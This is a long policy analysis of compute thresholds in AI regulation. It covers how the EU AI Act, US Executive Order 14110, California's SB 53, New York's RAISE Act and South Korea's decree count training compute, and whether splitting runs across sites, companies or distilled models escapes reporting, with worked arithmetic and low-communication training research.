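In a longer chain, the total can grow further. If three companies in turn each add just under a third of the compute used to train the model they receive, A's 9 × 10^24 FLOP grows to about 2.1 × 10^25. This assumes that "original model" means the one each company starts from, which the guidelines don't specify. If it always means A's model, the total reaches about 1.8 × 10^25, still well above the level.

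Companies that planned such a chain together would be taking a legal risk, because work that one does on another's behalf counts as the same provider's. The Commission could also disregard the one-third test or designate the model, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

If B neither knows nor can estimate A's compute, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold. When the original model is outside the systemic-risk class, that threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. B's 2 × 10^24 is far above that, so B becomes a provider and has to count the compute behind A's weights, even though it could not estimate that amount.

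### Copies trained separately and then averaged

A developer can train several copies of a model separately and average their weights into one. Under the guidelines, the merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train all the copies. Four copies trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each make a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although each copy alone is well below the threshold.

If the copies branch from a common base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once. With a base of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and four branches of 1.5 × 10^24 each, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up the four finished copies would count the base four times and give 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The annex doesn't cover this case, but counting the base once fits its wording better, since the developer performed those operations only once.

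The rule on averaging also matters for training at several sites, because averaging the copies only once, at the end, is the extreme case of low-communication training. The EU total doesn't depend on how often the copies exchange updates, so a developer can't lower it by having its sites communicate less.

Merging two independently trained models doesn't double their capability, which is a reasonable objection to adding up their training compute. Erben and colleagues accept the sum for averaged weights but propose an exception for mixture-of-experts models whose subnetworks are built from existing models. Only some of these subnetworks work on each word fragment, and the proposal would count only the most compute-intensive of the existing models.

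Under that exception, ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would combine into one that still counted as 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but saw no evidence that they would. The Commission's rule gives 9 × 10^25 for the same model, because it includes all pre-existing weights that the developer builds in. The Commission's choice seems safer for a threshold that developers have reasons to avoid.

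### A model distilled from a larger one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent model. The student can gain much of the parent's ability with far less compute, and the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent.

Suppose a parent model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, this adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer mixes this text with other data and trains a 70-billion-parameter student on ten trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. If the developer makes the parent's text publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it no longer counts either, and the total falls to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

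Leaving out the parent's training has a practical justification. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a parent's compute has passed into a student, and a student may learn from several parents, some belonging to other companies. Counting every parent in full would also put many small models above the threshold.

The parent will usually be above the level, so the Commission should already know about it if it is on the market. The case is harder if the parent never leaves the developer's own computers. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether using the parent to train a commercial student meets that description.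 If it doesn't, a developer could use a very large model privately, sell only the student and notify the Commission of neither.

### Which divisions lower the count

Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing jobs to stay below a regulatory threshold. As the cases above show, only some forms of it work against the EU threshold.

| How the work is divided | Effect under the EU guidelines |
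|---|---|
| Between sites, machines or periods | None |
| Between stages run by the provider or its contractors | None |
| Between copies that the developer later averages | None |
| Between independent companies in turn | The model can pass 10^25 FLOP unreported if each addition is a third or less |
| Between a parent and a distilled student | The student's total leaves out the parent's training |
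| Between several models behind one product | Each model has its own total |

The last row describes products that send each request to whichever of several models suits it best. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the training compute of such models, and Erben and colleagues advise against one because choosing between models rarely produces abilities that none of them had. Replacing one large model with several small ones will probably result in a weaker product, which makes it a less appealing way to stay under a threshold. Distillation sacrifices less capability and is already common, so it looks like the more serious weakness.

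### When several companies train together

Suppose three companies each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at their own sites, to a single model. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its provider has to notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission will decide case by case. A member that only supplies computing power normally does not have to notify.

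The coordinator therefore has to collect figures from the other members, and its notice will be only as accurate as those figures. If one company commissions the model from another and sells it under its own name, the company that commissioned it is the provider.

The rules are hard to apply to a loose group of volunteers with no coordinator. Uploading the model to a public repository doesn't make the repository's host the provider, and there may be no company behind the group to fine. If the developers clearly exclude the EU when they release the model, a company that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the provider instead, even though it may have had no part in the training and no records of it.

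### Model-based thresholds outside the EU

The main rules outside the EU set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold but below the others.

| Rule | Level | What it counts | Main reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Not specified | Training plans, security, safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
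| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original run and later modifications | Public report on each new model; serious incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute | Not specified, but covers some distilled models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |
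| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Results of risk management | In effect since January 2026 |

The US order had no equivalent of "cumulative" and no list of what to count. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft applied to any "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. Under that wording, a developer could argue that two phases of 6 × 10^25 operations were two separate runs, neither reportable. The EU avoids this argument by counting compute per model.

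SB 53 is clearer about which stages count, since its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. But its duties fall on a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2 × 10^25, the model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. Three companies that each contributed 4 × 10^25 to a joint model could make the same argument. The heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the state a model's training compute, so officials couldn't tell from the required reports how close a developer had come to the threshold.

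The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, is the only one of these rules that deals directly with distillation. It covers a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The 70-billion-parameter student described above would probably fall below that threshold, since its 5 × 10^24 operations would cost around $3.5 million at the earlier price of about $7 million for 10^25. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, including a revenue test, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

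South Korea sets its threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. A system is covered only if it passes 10^26 operations, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer could therefore exceed the compute threshold and still dispute that it had anything to report. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

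### The EU rules in late 2026

The EU threshold appears to remain at 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July, mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, bans certain sexual imagery and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. None of these changes concerns the threshold, which the Commission can change by itself through a delegated act.

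LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, from an internal note seen by MLex, that reviewing the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi reported that two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October, includes no new threshold level among its milestones. The July 2025 guidelines also appear unrevised.

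The pressure to raise the threshold comes from the number of models above it. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of that number were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to about 2,000 models across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. They suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Providers of models on the market before 2 August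 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. These powers are for examining a finished model, and the regulation doesn't mention access to the machines that trained it.

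*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use.

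## Which threshold a split run escapes, and why

Splitting a training run across sites can take it below a facility-based threshold but not below a model-based one. A facility-based test depends on the largest single site, which gets smaller when a developer divides its hardware. A model-based test counts the total work across all sites, however the run is divided.

### The argument in four premises

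The argument rests on four premises:

1. A facility-based rule compares each site with the threshold separately.
2. When a developer divides a fixed amount of hardware, the largest part is smaller than the whole.
3. A model-based rule adds up the operations at every site.
4. A split run takes at least as many operations as the same run on one site.

Whether a rule applies its threshold to each site separately depends on its wording. Executive Order 14110 did, because it required all of a cluster's machines to be in a single data centre. A rule that treated linked sites as one cluster would count them together.

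The premise about dividing hardware is simple arithmetic, but it applies only if the developer actually divides the hardware. A developer that already owns a reportable site and adds a second for extra capacity still has to report the first.

Adding up operations across sites is also a matter of wording, and neither the US order's model threshold nor the EU's depends on location.

Splitting a training run across sites can't lower the total number of operations. Slow links between sites leave chips idle, which lowers utilisation and lengthens the run but adds no operations. If the model learns less from each operation because the sites rarely exchange updates, the developer needs more operations to reach the same quality. Dividing the work between models or companies can sometimes lower the total, but that doesn't require a second site.

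The European Commission's formula supplies the symbols L (time in seconds) and U (utilisation), and P stands for the peak capacity of a site. For a run on n sites, the tests are:

Facility-based: the largest of P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ is at least 10^20 FLOP/s

Model-based: P₁L₁U₁ + P₂L₂U₂ + … + PₙLₙUₙ is more than 10^26 FLOP

### A worked example

To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer's chips must average about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, this requires a peak capacity of about 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 146,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit rate.

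At a single site, the run exceeds both thresholds. The cluster is 45% above the facility threshold, and the model is at five times its threshold.

If the developer divides the chips equally between two sites, each site has a peak capacity of about 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Neither reaches 10^20, so nobody has to report a cluster. Each site performs 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the run still totals 5 × 10^26, so the developer has to report the model.

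The split doesn't have to be even, because the larger site stays below the facility threshold as long as it has less than about 69% of the chips. With an 80/20 split, the larger site has about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s and its owner has to report it.

The result is the same if splitting makes the run less efficient. If slow links cut utilisation from 40% to 35%, the same chips take 114 days instead of 100, but the total stays at 5 × 10^26 operations. If the run also needs 10% more operations, the total rises to 5.5 × 10^26.

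The number of sites needed depends on the number format, which the order left open. Under the dense 8-bit count, 50,500 H100s reach the threshold, so each of the two sites would exceed it and the developer would need three. Under the 8-bit count with sparsity, the developer would need six. A stricter count makes splitting harder, but splitting a run across enough small sites will still avoid the threshold.

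### A longer run escapes without a split

The developer could also avoid the facility threshold by using a single smaller cluster. At 40% utilisation, a site with a peak capacity of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^19 operations per second and completes the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 161 days. Its owner does not have to report the cluster, even though all the machines are in one building.

A developer can therefore use more sites to shorten the run, or fewer sites if the run can last longer. At 40% utilisation, a site just below the threshold performs almost 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the example run takes about 145 days at one such site, 73 at two and 49 at three.

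The run on the smaller site takes 161 days, which is longer than the usual two to four months for leading models, and ends two months later than the original run. A developer racing its competitors would probably prefer to split the run if its engineers could make that work, but a developer that can wait could use the smaller site and avoid the engineering that splitting requires.

A facility threshold limits how fast a developer can train without reporting, but not how much. Changing the rule to add together the capacity of linked sites would therefore cover a run split across sites, but it would still leave out a long run at a single site below the threshold.

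A lower threshold would catch more long runs. To catch all single-site runs of 10^26 FLOP that last six months or less at 40% utilisation, the threshold would have to be about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly the peak capacity of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. It would also cover many clusters that are never used for a 10^26 FLOP run.

### When every site is already above the threshold

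Splitting a run does not avoid reporting if each site is large enough to be reportable by itself. The leading developers now have sites that large, judging by estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI measures a site's size in H100 equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one as the peak performance of one H100, so a site reaches the order's threshold at 101,000 H100 equivalents, counting dense 16-bit performance.

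The table shows one large site for each of five developers, with estimates dated between late March and late May 2026. The last column gives the number of equal sites the developer would have to split the hardware across to get below the threshold.

| Site | Developer using it | H100 equivalents | Peak capacity (FLOP/s) | Equal sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 7.5 × 10^20 | 8 |
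| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 | 6.8 × 10^20 | 7 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, among others | 560,000 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 6 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 510,000 | 5.0 × 10^20 | 6 |
| Pryor (North) | Google DeepMind | 310,000 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 4 |

These sites have probably grown since. Epoch AI projected about a million H100 equivalents or more for Colossus 2, Prometheus and Stargate Abilene by November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first by electrical power available to computing hardware, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate Abilene with 824.

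Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if the estimate for Prometheus were too high by that factor, the site would still have more than five times the capacity that triggers a report.

The difference between Epoch AI's definition of a data centre and the order's definition of a cluster matters more. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart, but the buildings might not be networked together. A lawyer could therefore argue that some of these sites are several smaller clusters under the order.

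When Colossus 1 became the largest site in September 2024, it had about 100,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly the order's threshold. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. By the end of May 2026, about 20 of the sites in Epoch AI's data were above the threshold, measured by dense 16-bit performance.

As training runs grow, avoiding the threshold takes more sites. Epoch AI's introduction to its data centre hub projected that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A developer would have to spread that hardware across 25 sites to keep each one below 10^20 FLOP/s. It would be much more natural to use two or three sites, each far above the threshold.

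The objection is therefore right about most split runs at the very frontier, but weaker for a run like the one in the worked example. Prometheus, at its May 2026 size and 40% utilisation, could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days if Meta used the whole site for the run. A developer without access to such a site could still do the same run across smaller ones.

Smaller sites are common, even among the largest companies. In spring 2026, according to Epoch AI, Google had about 80,000 H100 equivalents at Papillion, 87,000 at Lancaster and 89,000 at Storey County. Each site was below the threshold on the dense 16-bit count, but together they had about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to complete the example run in about 57 days at 40% utilisation. A company can therefore own two and a half times the threshold capacity at sites that are all exempt, though Epoch AI's figures don't indicate that Google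 trains one model across these three.

Google would still have had to report larger sites such as Pryor, so a government would have known that Google had a lot of hardware. A company that owned only medium-sized sites would not have appeared in the reports.

The objection also depends on the threshold staying where it is. A government that wanted reports on only the few largest clusters might raise it to 10^21 FLOP/s. Prometheus would then have been exempt in May 2026, and a developer could have split a run across two sites of that size without either owner having to report.

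### When the aim is to map capacity

A facility-based rule may not be meant to find training runs. The Commerce Department's September 2024 draft, for example, aimed partly to count the US companies with the hardware to develop powerful models. According to the Federal Register, the government could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model, so that the defence industry would have the models it needed.

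A government can use a list of large clusters to track computing capacity even if the list contains no information about training. The list includes machines that serve users today and could train a model next month. A government can also use it to learn of new capacity long before a developer has chosen a model to train. Because the list is meant to record machines rather than training runs, missing a run is not a failure of the list.

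But splitting makes the list incomplete too. In the worked example, two sites with a combined capacity of 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s are missing from it, although their owner can use them together for one very large job. If the government wants to know which companies have enough hardware to develop powerful models, it needs each company's total capacity, which a test of single sites doesn't provide. The omission matters less if the government mainly wants to know where the largest concentrations of chips are, for instance to protect them from attack.

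The strength of this defence therefore depends on what the map is for. It justifies a facility-based rule that misses a run, but not one that misses a company with a lot of hardware at medium-sized sites.

### When either test is enough

The US order had a model-based threshold as well as a facility-based one, and meeting either required a report. Section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) lists models above 10^26 operations "and" clusters at 10^20 operations per second, but the "and" only joins two items in a list. The Commerce draft made this clearer by putting "or" between them.

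A US company that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations across two sites still had to report the model. Splitting the run removed only the separate requirement to report the cluster.

The developer's report would normally be more informative than the facility report, but the missing facility report could matter if the developer rented its hardware. The owner of a single large site would have reported its location and capacity, giving the government a second account from a different company. With the run split between two sites below the threshold, the government would have only the developer's account.

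The facility-based test was almost irrelevant to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, which a cluster at 10^20 operations per second could complete in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation. About 100 H100s could do the same in 30 days, so developers didn't need a reportable cluster or a way to split one.

Splitting a training run across sites did not defeat the order's main reporting scheme. The order covered any case that met either of two tests, and a split run still met the model-based one.

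### The foreign-customer test, which required both

Section 4.2(c) of the same order contained a test with the opposite structure. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The Secretary was to set the technical conditions for deciding which models could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity. Until then, under section 4.2(c)(iii), a model qualified if it both required more than 10^26 operations and was "trained on a computing cluster" that met the same conditions as a reportable cluster, including being housed in a single data centre.

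Here "and" means that the same model has to meet both conditions. Its training must total more than 10^26 FLOP over all sites and use a site with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s.

Splitting a run can therefore make it fail the whole test. If a foreign customer rents two sites of 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s and uses them for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run has five times the compute required by the first condition but fails the second. The order would not treat the resulting model as potentially useful for cyberattacks, even if it were identical to one trained at a single site. The 161-day run at a single smaller site would fail the test in the same way.

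A US company that split its run owed a report as the model's developer. If a foreign company did the same on rented US machines, it could have caused no report from either its cloud provider or the owner of a large cluster. Oddly, the weaker test applied to the customers who worried the government more, since the order justified section 4.2(c) by a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

The order doesn't explain why the test included a cluster condition as well as a total for computation. One possible reason is that a cloud company knows the capacity of its own clusters but has to estimate how much computation a customer will use. The cluster condition would let the company ignore every customer at its smaller sites. That would save work, but a customer with something to hide would choose those sites.

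### Sites above the threshold and rented shares

The combined test is harder to escape at large sites because its capacity condition applies to the whole cluster rather than the customer's share. Suppose a foreign customer rents 30,000 H100s in a cluster of 200,000. At 40% utilisation, the customer reaches 10^26 operations in about 97 days. The run meets both conditions, because the whole cluster also exceeds 10^20 dense 16-bit operations per second.

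A customer who wanted to avoid the test would therefore have to use small sites, not just rent a few chips at each site. This would rule out many of today's largest sites.

Whether a model counts is less clear if only part of its training takes place on a qualifying cluster. In the 80/20 division of the example run, the larger site has 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s and qualifies, while the smaller one has about 2.9 × 10^19 and does not. The better reading is that the model counts, because the order doesn't say that all the training has to take place on the qualifying cluster. The customer could still argue that it doesn't count because one of the two clusters used doesn't qualify.

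The same reading would cover a run split between two sites that both exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Otherwise, a customer could avoid reporting an already reportable run by adding a second site, and the test would be of very little use.

### The January 2024 draft rule on cloud providers

No cloud company had to report under the interim test until Commerce made the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared on 29 January and was open for comment until 29 April. Most of it concerned how cloud companies should verify the identity of foreign customers, but Section 7.308 contained the duty to report the training of large models.

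The draft section omitted both the 10^26-operation figure and the reference to a single data centre. A model would count if it met conditions that the department would publish later in "interpretive rules", which explain how an agency reads its regulations. The draft's only example of a condition was that the compute used to pre-train the model exceeded a specified quantity. That test would be purely model-based, so splitting a run between sites would not avoid it.

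Before the first interpretive rule, it would have been unclear whether a split run was covered. The order's interim test applied until the Secretary set other conditions, so a cloud company could argue that the cluster requirement remained and that a split run was exempt. But the draft's definition also covered models with the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", for which the order set a threshold of 10^26 operations with no cluster requirement. On that reading, a split run was covered from the start if the model had capabilities that could aid cyberattacks.

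The draft would have required a report on any transaction for a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of such a model. This wording is broad enough to cover a cloud company that supplies one of two sites, but it is unclear about whether the company's share of the computing has to be enough on its own to produce the model.

The Bureau gave four examples of reportable transactions:

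- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on a US cloud company's machines.
- A US company invests in a foreign company by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a large model.
- A US company starts training a model for a foreign customer below the technical conditions, then learns during training that the model will meet them.
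- A US company trains a large model for a foreign customer on machines in a building that another company owns.

None of the examples involves a run at two sites or with two cloud companies. But the last one makes clear that, at least for these reports, the company that does the training has to report it, not the owner of the building. The order's cluster definition left that question open.

The duty to report depended on what the cloud company knew. "Knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, and a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. A company that rented out half the hardware for a split run might have to report the run if the customer had discussed the other half. If the customer had not mentioned a second site and the company had no reason to suspect one, it would know only about its own half.

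In the worked example, each company's half is 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If the department had set the threshold at 10^26 operations alone, each company's share would have been large enough to require a report. The customer would have had to split the run into at least five equal shares to bring each one down to 10^26, and six to bring each one below it.

A cloud company had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and details of training practices and security. The required contents didn't include the hardware's location or capacity.

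The Bureau could still have worked out from a company's report roughly how much hardware a run needed. At 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days needs a peak capacity of about 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the company had no site of that size, the Bureau would have had reason to ask where the rest of the hardware was.

The draft also left a geographical gap because it excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies from the definition of a US provider. A foreign customer could rent one site in the United States and another from a subsidiary abroad, and only the US site would clearly fall under the rule. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but advised the Bureau to delay the model reports until allied countries had agreed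 to adopt complementary rules. Waiting for allies seems sensible for split runs, since a customer can place part of a run wherever no rule applies.

### What became of the draft

The Department of Commerce appears never to have completed the rule. In March 2025, the text in a policy archive was still titled "Proposed Rule", two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for reports on foreign training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021. The foreign-customer test needed a final regulation to take effect, so it seems no cloud company ever had to file a report under it.

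The government has since addressed foreign use of rented chips again, this time with export licences instead of training reports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a rule released in November aims to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

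The BIS interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

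This rule depends on who the customer is, so it can apply whether or not the customer trains a model. A customer that splits a run across several data centres might still escape the rule by renting less than a "significant" amount at each one, unless the Bureau adds the amounts together.

### Four designs compared

A drafter can require a report when the facility test is met, when the model test is met, when either is met, or only when both are met. The table applies these four designs to the worked example, with thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s for the facility and 10^26 FLOP for the model. Under every design, the 161-day run on one smaller site has the same result as the split run.

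| Design | One site of 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Two equal sites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility only | Cluster report | No report | The order's cluster test taken alone |
| Model only | Model report | Model report | EU AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| Either | Both reports | Model report | Section 4.2(b) of the US order |
| Both | Report on the foreign customer's run | No report | Section 4.2(c)(iii) of the US order |

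## Network speed as a test of whether two sites are one cluster

If a rule does not require a cluster's machines to be in one data centre, whether two linked sites count as one cluster depends only on the rule's network speed condition. That condition was over 300 Gbit/s in the Commerce draft and over 100 Gbit/s in California's bill. A speed threshold works as a test only if sites that train a model together need faster links than sites that share only ordinary traffic.

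### What the condition means over long distances

"Transitively connected" means that sites can be linked through other sites. Suppose a company has sites in Chicago, Denver and Seattle, each with a capacity of 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Links of 400 Gbit/s run from Chicago to Denver and from Denver to Seattle. All three sites then belong to one set, even though no cable runs directly from Chicago to Seattle, and their combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second exceeds the threshold.

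Every link in the chain has to be fast enough. If the company sends all traffic between its three sites through equipment limited to 100 Gbit/s, the sites count as separate clusters again.

The chain of connections has no obvious end. Large data centres connect to the internet through exchange points, often at hundreds of gigabits per second, so a literal reading could count machines as one cluster even when they belong to companies that have no dealings with each other. Reading "data center networking" as the network inside a building would prevent this, but it would also exclude private fibre between two sites of one company.

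The draft in the Federal Register does not define "transitively connected" or specify where to measure the speed. Suppose eight 100 Gbit/s channels join two sites, and each site has 60,000 H100s in 7,500 eight-chip machines. Whether the sites count as one cluster then depends on which speed is measured.

| Where the speed is measured | Speed | One cluster under the 300 Gbit/s draft? |
|---|---|---|
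| One port or channel | 100 Gbit/s | No |
| The whole link | 800 Gbit/s | Yes |
| One machine's share of the link | About 0.1 Gbit/s | No |

If the test measures one port, an owner can avoid it by buying eight slow channels instead of two fast ones. If it measures each machine's share of the link, it would almost never count two large sites as one cluster, because giving 7,500 machines 300 Gbit/s each takes 2,250 terabits per second. Microsoft advertises up to 400 terabits per second for the entire network between its AI data centres. Measuring the whole link makes the most sense because training software can spread its data over several channels, so the rest of this section uses that measure.

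### What training sends between sites

Training is sensitive to delays in the intermediate results that chips exchange within each step, so developers usually keep that traffic inside a site. They send mainly the adjustments from the end of each step over the long link between sites.

Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters this way on 3,072 chips, half of them near Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. The chips first combined their adjustments within each site, so less data had to cross the long link. They also kept computing while the data travelled. Utilisation fell only from 51% at one site to 49% at two. Google has also trained its Gemini models across several sites.

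The amount of data depends on the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters fills 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. Sending it once takes about 21 seconds at 300 Gbit/s and 64 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. The average speed that two sites need in each direction is:

average speed = size of one exchange ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

With ten-second steps and an exchange after every step, the sites need 640 Gbit/s, well over both limits. If they exchange only every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds for each exchange and need about 1.3 Gbit/s. A model ten times as large would need about 13 Gbit/s on the same schedule.

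A developer who only wants to get under the limit can exchange much more often than that. Exchanging every three steps needs about 213 Gbit/s, and exchanging every seven steps needs about 91 Gbit/s.

These averages assume that the chips keep working while the data travel. If the chips stop and wait, exchanging data every 500 steps leaves them idle about 11% of the time on a 10 Gbit/s link, but only 1.3% on a 100 Gbit/s link. Adding sites also raises the required speed. When eight sites pass the data around in a ring, a common method, each sends 1.75 times as much as when there are two, so the required average rises from 1.3 Gbit/s to about 2.2 Gbit/s.

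### Training with fewer exchanges

In low-communication training, each site starts from the same parameters and trains its copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared model, and start the next round from that model.

The method in its present form comes from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which adapted an older technique for training on data held on many separate devices. It added momentum to the shared model's updates, so that each update also moves the model partly in the direction of earlier ones. The models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million parameters. Eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps did slightly better than conventional training with the same compute and data. Longer intervals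 made the model slightly worse. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the link speeds that larger models would need, including one with 405 billion parameters and 26-second steps. The table shows the speed at which that model's chips would spend 95% of their time computing and 5% waiting for data.

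| Exchange after every | Speed needed | Over 100 Gbit/s? | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (conventional training) | 324 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| 10 steps | 184 Gbit/s | Yes | No |
| 50 steps | 60 Gbit/s | No | No |
| 100 steps | 34 Gbit/s | No | No |
| 300 steps | 13 Gbit/s | No | No |

The 300 Gbit/s limit barely covers even conventional training of this model. If the developer accepts 10% waiting time instead of 5%, conventional training needs only about 268 Gbit/s, which is below the limit.

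Mixture-of-experts models need faster links for their size because they do less computing per parameter between exchanges. In simulation, one with 671 billion parameters needed 687 Gbit/s for conventional training and 28 Gbit/s with an exchange every 300 steps.

### How large the published runs are

Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, with copies of each model exchanging updates every 30 steps. They compared the models' loss (prediction error) with that of conventional training on the same amount of data. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for a model of 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was 0.29% higher with four copies and 0.19% lower with two.

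In the original method, every site must wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at each step, in rotation. A central program collects the fragments from whichever sites are ready and sends back the merged version while the sites keep training. Sending one fragment at a time avoids sudden peaks in network traffic.

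In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with one-second steps and 95% of the time spent computing, conventional training needed a network speed of 198 Gbit/s. The paper's method needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s when the exchanged numbers were compressed to four bits. In real training, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for a conventionally trained model.

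They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, reports link speeds of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and says the run went more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. The technical paper is more cautious about that comparison. The researchers had not reserved extra network capacity, but a company planning a large conventional run would. The link speed matters more here because it is at most a twentieth of California's limit.

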